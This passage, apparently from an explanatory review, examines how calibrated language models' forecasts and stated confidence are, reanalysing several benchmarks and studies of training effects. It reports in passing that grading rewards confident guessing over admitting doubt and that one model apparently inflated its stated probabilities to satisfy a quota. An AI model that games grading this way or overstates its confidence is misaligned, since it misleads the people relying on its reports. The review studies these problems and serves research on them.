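The likely cause is the wording of the prompt. It asks for the model's confidence "that the answer is 'yes'", so a model that is 95% sure of "no" should write 5. GPT-5.2 seems to have written 95, its confidence in its own answer. It answered "no" 231 times, but only one of its 300 numbers was below 50. The scoring treated the 95 as a 95% forecast of "yes", so a correct "no" got a Brier score of 0.9025 instead of 0.0025.

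The paper's totals support this reading. Multiplying each confidence group's listed accuracy by its size and adding the results gives 121 questions. Exactly 121 questions resolved "yes", whereas GPT-5.2 answered 196 correctly. The "accuracy" column therefore gives the share of "yes" outcomes, which is the right comparison only if GPT-5.2's numbers are probabilities of "yes". The ECE of 0.395 is the gap between GPT-5.2's average number, 79.8, and the 40.3% of questions that resolved "yes". This reading is still an inference, because the published totals do not show which number went with which answer.

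The other models seem to have misread the prompt to different degrees. Claude mostly followed it, giving 191 "no" answers and 177 numbers below 50.

| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Average confidence minus accuracy | Published Brier score | Estimated Brier score after rereading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 4.5 points | 0.227 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 9.4 points | 0.339 | 0.22 |
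| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 12.3 points | 0.347 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 14.8 points | 0.433 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 16.0 points | 0.346 | 0.26 |

The fourth column largely avoids the problem. Nel's average confidence fits the grouped figures only if a 5 counts as 95% confidence in "no", so it comes out the same whether a model wrote 5 or 95. The last column treats the Brier score in the same way. If c is the confidence in the answer given and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

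Brier score = mean of c² − 2 × mean of c·z + share of right answers

For GPT-5.2, the published averages give roughly 0.663 − 2 × 0.534 + 0.653 = 0.25. These are estimates from grouped data, so differences of 0.01 between models mean little.

Some overconfidence clearly remains. All five models were more confident than accurate, and when they claimed over 90% confidence, they were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time. But two of Nel's conclusions look much weaker. The first is that only Claude beat a forecaster who always states the overall frequency of "yes" (a score of 0.24). After the rereading, DeepSeek also beats that forecaster, Kimi-K2 roughly matches it, and the other two are only slightly worse.

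The second claim is that reasoning hurts calibration. GPT-5.2 no longer has the largest gap between confidence and accuracy, since Qwen3's is larger. The three models that Nel lists as using extended or enhanced reasoning still have larger gaps than the other two. But the models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that reasoning caused the larger gaps.

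The results for high confidence are also based on few questions. DeepSeek's error rate of 14.7% corresponds to 5 wrong answers out of 34, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 30%, so DeepSeek might be only slightly overconfident when it gives near-certain forecasts. Claude gave a number of 90 or more on just 20 questions, of which 6 resolved "no". If Claude were well calibrated, about one would have. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the difference, but some of the six may be correct "no" answers whose number was misread.

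KalshiBench tested models without search, so its results may not apply fully to forecasters in practical use. Claude's training data stopped in April 2025, about six months before the questions resolved. A forecaster with that gap in its knowledge should be less confident, and failing to be is a real flaw, but a system that can look up the news may not have the same flaw.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) also used questions from Kalshi but gave every model the same recent news and the current market prices. Over 1,367 events, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had ECEs of 0.041 to 0.043, compared with 0.069 for the market price. These models were much better calibrated than any in KalshiBench, and they could not have achieved this just by copying the price. The comparison with KalshiBench doesn't show how much the news helped, because the models and questions also differed,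 and 76% of the events were about sports. The models also gave a probability for each outcome without a separate yes-or-no answer, which makes the confusion in KalshiBench less likely.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Questions with numerical answers avoid that confusion because the outcome either falls inside the stated range or does not. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked models for 90% ranges on 1,000 such questions, including how large the silver market's supply deficit would be in 2025. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025. The answers came out between September 2025 and January 2026.

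None of the eleven models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, luck typically moves such a figure by no more than two or three points, too little to explain the shortfall. Errors in the recorded answers may explain some of the shortfall, since a program produced the questions from news articles and any such error would count as a miss.

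Coverage also depended on the size of the number. Most models covered over 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but under 65% of answers above 100,000.

Qin and Andriushchenko also used a proper score that penalizes width. For a 90% range from l to u, it is

score = ln(u / l) + 20 × (distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range, in logarithms)

where the second term is zero if the outcome falls inside, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives a range of 100 to 200 and the outcome is 250. The score is ln 2 + 20 × ln(250/200) = 5.2. A range of 50 to 400 would have scored only ln 8 = 2.1, even though it is much less precise. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.3 on this measure while covering three quarters of the outcomes, which suggests that some of its misses were very large. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranges were wide and still caught only 68% of the outcomes. For a model like that, the problem is partly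 that the ranges are in the wrong place.

All the models tended to give wider ranges on questions where their central estimate was further off, but did not widen them enough. Coverage was also lower when the prompt did not name a confidence level, falling from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the evidence on language models' calibration as mixed, and cites a 2022 finding that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt was suitable.

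QuantSightBench also ran the same models at several levels of reasoning effort, which KalshiBench did not do. In these tests, the models received a short background text and could not search.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 77.1% | 65.4% | 69.9% | 63.1% |
| Medium | 78.4% | 69.7% | 71.4% | not available |
| High | 76.0% | 72.6% | 72.7% | 65.0% |

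More reasoning brought Opus 4.5's coverage seven points closer to the 90% target. The gains for Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.1's decline from medium to high effort, were small enough to be partly noise. These results don't support the idea that reasoning generally makes models more overconfident, though even at high effort all four models were at least 14 points below the target. Other experiments on reasoning length have had less favorable results.

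Search did not clearly help the stronger models either. GPT-5.1 covered 74.6% of outcomes with search, slightly less than it did without search at any effort level, while weaker models such as GLM-4.7 gained more. Across all models, coverage fell from about 86% on questions with one round of searching to 65% on those with five. Qin and Andriushchenko think this is mostly because the questions with more searching were harder, since a model that finds the answer immediately has no reason to keep searching.

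### Forecasts of a model's own success

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a model's forecasts of its own ability. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes. They told it to choose problems it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions, and to give a probability for each. The model then worked on them for almost three weeks with web search, numerical computation and parallel copies of itself.

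The researchers excluded 13 entries, mostly because the problem was already solved or its statement was flawed. On the remaining 87, the model's average forecast was 61.7%, or about 54 solutions, but it solved only 9. The researchers had these proofs checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, although a few of the checks assume geometric facts not yet in Lean's library.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
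|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A forecaster who knew the overall success rate in advance and stated 10% for every problem would have scored 0.09. Unlike that constant forecast, the model's forecasts gave some guidance about which problems to try first. A randomly chosen solved problem had a 71% chance of having a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one, where 50% would mean no ability to rank. Of the 17 problems the model rated at 75% or more, 4 were solved, while 17 problems picked at random would have yielded fewer than 2 solutions on average.

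The evidence for good ranking is weaker than the evidence for overconfidence. With only nine successes, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval for the 71% at roughly 52% to 91%. The successes were also not independent, since one argument settled two related problems and another settled three. The overconfidence is far too large for the small number of successes or their dependence to explain. It also barely changes if the excluded entries are restored, which gives 13 successes out of 100 against an average forecast of 62.4%.

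However, the way the model chose the problems may have inflated its forecasts. The researchers asked for exactly 100 problems with at least a 50% chance, so a model that could find only twenty had to break the instruction or exaggerate. Almost half of the forecasts are in the lowest group, with an average just above the required minimum, as one would expect if the model overstated chances to fill the list. The study also doesn't measure how well the model forecasts below 50%.

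Problem difficulty probably explains much of why this 51-point gap is so much larger than the gaps in KalshiBench. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on questions ranging from science trivia to law-school logic problems, after publicly registering their analysis plan. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on some easy ones. Psychologists have long seen the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

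To vary difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to give the probability that the guess would be correct to within a certain number of years. Life tables supplied the correct probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. With wider margins, they tended to be underconfident.

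A simple explanation is that a model's confidence falls less than its accuracy as questions get harder. If a harder question lowers the chance of success by 40 points but the model's confidence by only 10, overconfidence grows by 30 points without any change in the model. A single overconfidence figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were.

The results on the age-at-death questions are also evidence against the idea that reasoning causes overconfidence. The five reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence and a score of 54.2%, while the six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and a score of 52.8%. The two groups again contain different models, but here the difference is in the opposite direction from Nel's.

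### Full systems that hedge

The performance of a language model with little added software is a poor guide to how well the best AI forecasters perform. Metaculus enters its own bots in its forecasting contests. Each bot gives one language model a news summary and a standard prompt. These bots used to place near the top, but in spring 2026, for the first time, none reached the top ten.

Full systems may also be underconfident. The main evidence is that Alur and colleagues found their models hedged towards 50%. Moving the forecasts away from 50% helped most for those between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. The developers suspect that post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers, makes models hedge.

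Averaging could produce the same result even if no individual run was cautious. Suppose an event looks 50% likely at first, and two runs each find a different, independent piece of evidence that raises the probability to 80%. Someone with both pieces should multiply the odds, 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, and say 94%, but the average of the two runs is still 80%. Disagreement between runs has a similar effect. Five forecasts of 95% and five of 20% average to 57.5%, which is closer to 50% than any of the ten. Almost the same adjustment improved the superforecasters' combined forecasts on ForecastBench, so this kind of hedging is not unique to language models.

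The measurement also comes from a backtest, where leaks can make a system look more cautious than it is, so the result would be stronger if it came from live questions.

A few individual forecasts look like hedging as well. Schwarz (2026), in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, describes an audit in which expert forecasters examined 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. One question was whether New York's 2025 mayoral election would draw more than 1.3 million ballots. The agent multiplied the 1.1 million votes in the primary by the usual ratio of 1.22 and got 1.34 million. It then dismissed the ratio as unstable and gave a 25% probability, but over two million people voted.

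His other examples are less convincing as cases of underconfidence. The agent gave 8% to a UN ceasefire resolution and 10% to direct talks between the United States and Venezuela, and both happened. These forecasts underrated the chance of change, but they were bold because they were close to zero. The agent was also confident and wrong when it gave 85% to the Argentine peso falling by at least 8%, since the peso fell by about 5%. The auditors selected the forecasts because they had gone badly, so even the clear case of hedging cannot show how common hedging is.

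## How training shapes the confidence a model states

Alur and colleagues suspect that post-training makes their models hedge. Most researchers who have compared models before and after post-training found instead that it makes the models overconfident. Both can happen because developers combine post-training methods differently. The usual methods do not reward a model for giving the right probability of a future event.

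### What next-word training rewards

Every language model starts as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. At each point in a document, it gives a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts it to reduce

loss = −ln(probability given to the word that came next)

In pretraining, a model's next-word predictions are scored with the logarithmic score. Because this score is proper, the model does best on average by giving each word a probability that matches how often it appears in that context.

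Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that this training also calibrates base models on whole answers. If someone asks for the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, and the model's confidence in it is the total probability of all such wordings. Suppose a base model puts 70% on its favorite answer in a large group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce its average loss by

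0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.3) − 0.6 × ln(0.7 / 0.6) = 0.023

per question. The change is simple, so training should already have made it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such change would reduce its loss. That training really finds all the easy changes is an assumption, for which they have only partial proofs.

To test the theory, researchers asked a model each question 50 times and used the share of responses that gave the most common answer as its confidence. They ran more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

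### Why this does not calibrate forecasts

Next-word training rewards a model for predicting what people write, which can differ from what happens. Suppose nine in ten news previews of one kind of merger call it likely to close, but only seven in ten of those mergers close. A model that predicts the previews perfectly will write "likely to close" nine times in ten. The training text also contains reports of how the mergers ended, but the model rarely has to predict those reports from what people knew beforehand, because training mixes documents from many dates.

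The theory also covers only questions that resemble the training data, and questions about events after the knowledge cutoff may not resemble it. It also requires that the model can predict its own answer before it starts writing, which is hard when it has to reason its way to one. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became poorly calibrated when they worked through mathematics problems step by step. The models were underconfident, since the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right on the easier problems but often had only a modest lead over the others. AI forecasters usually reason at length before they give a number, so the theory gives no reason to expect them to be well calibrated.

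A language model writes its forecast as text, and its internal probabilities are for what to write next. Before writing "70%", it might give "70" a 40% chance of being the next number and "80" a 30% chance. Neither the 40% nor the 30% is the probability of the event. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that a model therefore learns how people express confidence but not how often those people are right. The argument is plausible, but they offer no experiment of their own to support it, and their company builds the kind of numerical model they recommend in place of language models.

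### How grading favors a firm guess

In post-training, developers usually start by training the base model to imitate good example answers. This step uses the same proper score as before. Then they have the model write its own answers, grade them, and adjust the model to make highly graded answers more likely. The grade may reflect which answer people prefer or whether the answer matches an answer key.

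Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain how grading against an answer key rewards guessing over expressing doubt. Suppose a model's best guess at someone's birthday has a 25% chance of being right. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, the guess scores 0.25 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Any chance of being right, however small, gives guessing the higher average score. Of the ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit at most.

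They propose announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper lists 2, which doesn't match its formula.) The birthday guess would now earn 0.25 − 0.75 × 3 = −2 points on average, so the model should decline. A model that is 80% sure would earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average and should answer. This would teach a model when to answer but not what confidence to state, because a right or wrong answer gets the same score whether the model was 80% or 99% sure.

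Right-or-wrong grading can also distort the probabilities inside the model. Imagine a question with two possible answers, where A is right with a probability of 0.7 given everything the model has learned. If the model answers A in a share p of its attempts, its average grade is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

If A is the correct answer to 70% of questions of some kind and B to the rest, a model can answer A with probability p and B otherwise, scoring 1 when it is correct and 0 when it is wrong. A calibrated model, with p at 0.7, averages 0.58, while a model that always answers A averages 0.70, so training on this grade pushes p towards 1. The average grade equals one minus the expected absolute error of p as a forecast of A, and scoring a forecaster's stated probabilities by absolute error rewards exaggeration in the same way.

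If the grade depends only on the answer, "A, 55% sure" and "A, 95% sure" earn the same grade, so the grading neither makes the stated confidence more accurate nor raises it. Graders who prefer confident answers could raise it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites a finding by Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) that reward models, which developers train to imitate human preferences, often score confident answers higher whether or not they are right.

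### Models before and after post-training

A chart in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 made this problem widely known. It compared the probabilities the model gave its answers to multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were right. The two matched well before reinforcement learning (the training stage that uses grades) and much less well afterwards. Kalai and colleagues reprint the chart, but it covers only one model, from more than three years ago.

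Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the comparison on six newer models whose base and post-trained versions are both public. They used MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and recorded the probability each model gave to A, B, C and D. They tested the post-trained versions both in plain text and in the chat format, which uses special markers to separate the user's messages from the model's. The table shows the ECE.

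| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Calibration got worse in all six models, and most of the decline was present before the chat format was introduced. Accuracy rose by about five points on average.

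The damage ranges from 0.05 for the large Llama model to 0.36 for the small Gemma. Nakkiran and colleagues provide some evidence on which part of post-training is responsible. They tested three models of the same lineage: Mistral 7B, a version trained to imitate example answers, and that version after further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The last was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this, because imitation training uses a proper scoring rule and the preference method does not. However, they tested only one lineage, and its base model is small and old.

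### The probability inside and the number on the page

Users usually see only what a model writes, which can differ widely from the probabilities inside it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July (or 7 March, if the month came first), 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong. Each answer looked certain on its own, and only repeating the question showed that the model had no reliable answer.

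Asking a model for a number does not reliably reveal its uncertainty. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also had the models state a percentage for each of the four options. Even the base models' written percentages were poorly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.39, compared with 0.06 for their internal probabilities. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the internal probabilities must add up to 100% across the possible next words, whereas the model can write 80% for all four options. Still, it shows that a model can have well-calibrated internal probabilities without being able to state well-calibrated percentages. After post-training, the percentages written in the chat format had an average ECE of 0.61.

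The written number does have a basis in the model's internal state, however. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied this in Gemma 3 27B, a model made by their employer, Google DeepMind. They gave the model trivia questions with its own answers and had it choose a confidence level. Then they took its internal state at the line break just after a low-confidence answer and copied it into a question where its confidence was high. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Copying in the other direction raised it, and copying the state one word later had no such effect. The model therefore forms an estimate around the time it finishes the answer and retrieves it when asked for its confidence. The estimate also contains information that the probabilities of the answer's words do not.

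That makes Vandeventer and colleagues' claim look too strong, at least for trivia. But an internal signal can be richer without being more accurate. In a related experiment in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the internal state largely explained both the written confidence and the confidence computed from word probabilities, so each seems to reflect it only partly. But the internal state distinguished right answers from wrong ones only 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Reading confidence directly from inside the model would not have helped there. Researchers also disagree about whether written or internal confidence is better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the result can depend on how the two are compared, even when the answers stay the same.

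### Whose answer it is

In their main experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model is more confident in an answer because the answer appears to be its own. They showed each model a question and one of its four answer options, placed either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model assigned to the word "true", a written percentage, and a choice from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high".

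On average, the models were 16 points more confident in the answer presented as their own on the first measure, 18 on the second and 27 on the third. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was also higher, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26. The size of the effect again depended on the model. The written percentage rose by 35 points for Qwen3 30B but by under 2 for Llama 3.1 70B. For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, the three measures rose by 8, 11 and 22 points. The pattern also held on mathematics problems and on questions without listed options.

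This result is surprising because models are known to tend to agree with users, which should have made them more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues think that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. The percentage prompt also asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so this difference in wording may explain some of the effect. On the multiple-choice questions, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, including options it would never have chosen.

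Users can show a model its own answer as if they had written it, then ask how confident it is that the answer is correct. In the study, this improved calibration without retraining. But confidence fell by a similar amount for right and wrong answers, so the method seems mostly to lower all the numbers. That helps an overconfident model but would hurt one that already hedges. The study did not test the method on forecasts.

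### OptimismBench

Besides being overconfident, a model could be too optimistic, expecting things to go well more often than they do. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to measure this optimism in 16 models from eight developers. They wrote 60 short scenarios on topics such as exams, businesses, public policy and health habits. In one, a student has attended most classes but still finds some topics less familiar than others. A model estimates the chance that the student passes and, in a separate conversation, the chance that the student does not pass. Most models answered each question ten times.

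The two answers should add up to 100. Cho and Koshiyama define the skew as

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

and call a model optimistic if its average is positive. Fourteen of the 16 models came out as optimistic, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Two were pessimistic, Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. When a scenario stated the probability outright, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, every model repeated it and the skew was zero. It therefore arises when a model has to make up a probability itself.

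The result was stable in other ways. The differences between models were 4.7 times as large as those between languages. Warning GPT-5.4 about optimism lowered its average estimate by 3.6 points, but its skew remained positive.

"Optimistic" is a misleading name for a positive skew. The skew formula is equivalent to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so it shows only whether the two answers add up to more than 100. A model that gives 55% to both success and failure gets +10, although it favors neither. An optimistic model that always gives 90% to success and 10% to failure gets 0. In Cho and Koshiyama's example, GPT-5.4 gives a student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, yet its score is −8, which counts as pessimistic.

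They also report the average answers of six models from a smaller run.

| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | optimistic |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | optimistic |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | optimistic |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | optimistic |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | optimistic |
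| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | pessimistic |

Three of the five models labeled "optimistic" give failure a higher probability than success. Haiku's gap is 6.6 points, slightly larger than that of Sonnet, which is labeled "pessimistic". Cho and Koshiyama note that GPT-5.4-mini inflates both answers, but they keep the "optimistic" label.

A better description of the main result is that most models give too much probability to whatever the question asks about. In forecasting, a model with a skew of +10 will on average rate an event ten points more likely when asked whether it will happen than when asked whether it will not happen. A user can cancel this skew by asking both ways and averaging P(happens) with 100 − P(does not happen).

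OptimismBench measures whether a model's two answers are inconsistent, but it cannot show which one is wrong, because the scenarios are invented and have no outcomes to compare the answers with. A model could be perfectly consistent on this benchmark and still forecast badly.

Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven base models with the chat versions that developers made from them.

| Model | Base skew | Chat skew | Change |
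|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
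| Mistral Small 24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered the skew in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs. It brought five of the eleven models closer to consistency and moved six further away. So post-training affects different models' probabilities differently, even though it worsened calibration in every model that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested.

Some of the pairs provide weak evidence. Only 11% of the Mistral base model's answers and about 60% of the two larger Llama base models' answers were in a readable format. Base models have not learned to follow instructions, so it is also unclear how meaningful their readable answers are. Models within a family share much of their training, so five Qwen results are weaker evidence than five independent ones. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Llama's developers rewarded helpfulness and Qwen's rewarded truthfulness,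 but they did not test this. Two Qwen models started well above zero and stayed there, and the one that started well below also kept its sign, so their claim that post-training "sets the sign" is too strong for Qwen.

### Proven and suspected causes

The reward used in post-training can harm or improve calibration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) compares training models to reason with a right-or-wrong reward and with the same reward plus a Brier score for their stated confidence. The right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse, and adding the Brier score made it better. Since the reward was the main difference, this is good evidence that it caused the change in calibration. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) also reports that rewarding forecasts with proper scores lowered both the Brier score and the expected calibration error (ECE).

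The experiments on whose answer it is and on the model's internal state also provide causal evidence, because the researchers changed one thing and the stated confidence changed. Comparisons of base and post-trained models show that post-training as a whole changes calibration, but they are weaker evidence about which part of it is responsible, because developers change several things at once.

It is plausible but unproven that popular tests make commercial models overconfident. Kalai and colleagues show that such tests reward guessing, and companies certainly want high scores, but there is no experiment in which a company changed its tests and got a better calibrated model. The opposite suspicion, that post-training causes the hedging in the Bridgewater system, is also plausible but unproven.

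The link to forecasting is the weakest part of the evidence, because the studies that compared base models with their post-trained versions used exam questions, trivia, mathematics and invented scenarios, not real future events. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) comes closer, since its models predict which of two research ideas will work better. After the models were trained with a right-or-wrong reward, their stated and actual success rates differed by 31 to 87 percentage points in the worst group of forecasts, though that group may contain only a few forecasts. The paper suggests that the reward made the models more decisive, but did not test this.

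Recent post-trained models can also give probabilities that are too low. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) calls GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 underconfident in predicting whether scientific claims would find support. About half of the claims did, and the models' average probability was lower. But their Brier scores were worse than those of a constant 50% forecast, so they must have been overconfident that some claims would fail, giving a very low chance to claims that later found support.

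## Why more thinking and more runs leave shared errors in place

A developer who cannot retrain a language model can still use more computation on each forecast by having the model reason for longer, search more or answer the same question many times. Searching adds facts, and averaging the answers cancels errors that differ from run to run. But an error that every run makes remains in the average, and longer reasoning sometimes only makes the model more confident in it.

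### What the best bots spend

Metaculus surveys the people who build bots for its contests. The *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* for fall 2025 received 39 replies, 29 from prize winners (grace_mclain, 2026). The winners' bots made about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the rest (p = 0.022) (Metaculus, 2026). Winners also used more research sources, an average of 1.75 compared with 1.00, and the number of sources had a correlation of 0.42 with the total score.

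These are correlations, and people who pay for 28 calls per question may also do other things better, such as testing their code. The calls were usually split between research, forecasting, critique and combining the results, so the survey cannot show whether the extra thinking or searching helped.

The next survey, Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, covers the spring 2026 contest and found weaker links. The correlation with the score was 0.20 for model calls and 0.19 for research sources. Bots that averaged several forecasts scored slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.19. None of the 33 features in the survey was significantly linked to the score after correction for the number of tests. But with only about 40 bots, a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true one from about −0.1 to 0.5, so the spring results neither confirm nor refute the fall ones.

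### Experiments on longer reasoning

Better evidence comes from experiments that give one model the same questions and change only how long it reasons. Their results disagree.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 300 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which labels many of its findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence. The model had to guess the hidden labels, with a reasoning budget of 0 to 24,576 tokens. On a scale from 0 for "low" to 3 for "very high", its average guess was 6% too high without reasoning and 21.3% too high with 384 tokens. On questions about how sure experts are that various substances cause cancer, the excess rose from 15.6% to 35.6%.

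Accuracy did not improve much either. On the climate statements, it rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a short budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. But "overconfidence" in this experiment has the unusual meaning that the model rated the science as more settled than the scientists did. It gave no confidence ratings for its own guesses.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models how confident they were in their own answers. They ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at three levels of effort on five sets of test questions. On average, accuracy and calibration both improved with more effort, although the researchers warn in their abstract that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. The improvement was clearest on graduate-level science questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy barely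 rose and the expected calibration error (ECE) grew.

The warning applies best to questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. On these, the ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude between low and high effort. Part of this rise comes from looking only at wrong answers. When every answer is wrong, the ECE equals the average confidence, so any increase in confidence raises it. For example, if more reasoning raised a model's accuracy from 75% to 83% and its confidence on every question from 80% to 85%, its overconfidence would shrink from 5 points to 2. But on the questions it still got wrong, its ECE would rise by 5 points.

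Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found that more reasoning effort had no consistent effect. They asked eleven models for 400 population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious, each with a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Nine of the models could reason, and most of those were tested at three levels of effort. The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the level of effort. More effort made the ranges wider but did not significantly change how often they contained the true value.

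This coverage is much lower than in QuantSightBench, perhaps partly because of the prompts' wording. At least some prompts used the term "95% confidence interval" for the requested range, which in statistics usually describes the sampling error of a survey. A model that applied this meaning would give a narrow range even if its estimate of the figure was very uncertain. Hobor and colleagues did not test this explanation.

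Their averages also combine very different results from different models. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 70.6% of the true value at low effort to 37.3% at high effort. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model used up its token budget before writing an answer on 88.8% of the questions, and the ones it did answer were easier. The rise in its typical error from 5.9% at low effort to 24.2% at high effort therefore may not mean that it got worse.

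Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, found that longer reasoning reduced overconfidence. They asked models to list every solution to problems that have many, such as all the timetables that avoid clashes between teachers and rooms. They then compared each model's confidence in its list with the share of solutions it had found. On the timetables, the average gap was more than 78 points for all three models that reasoned only briefly. It was at least 18 points smaller for their counterparts trained for long reasoning. Of these, OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap below 10, but the two open models still had gaps above 56.

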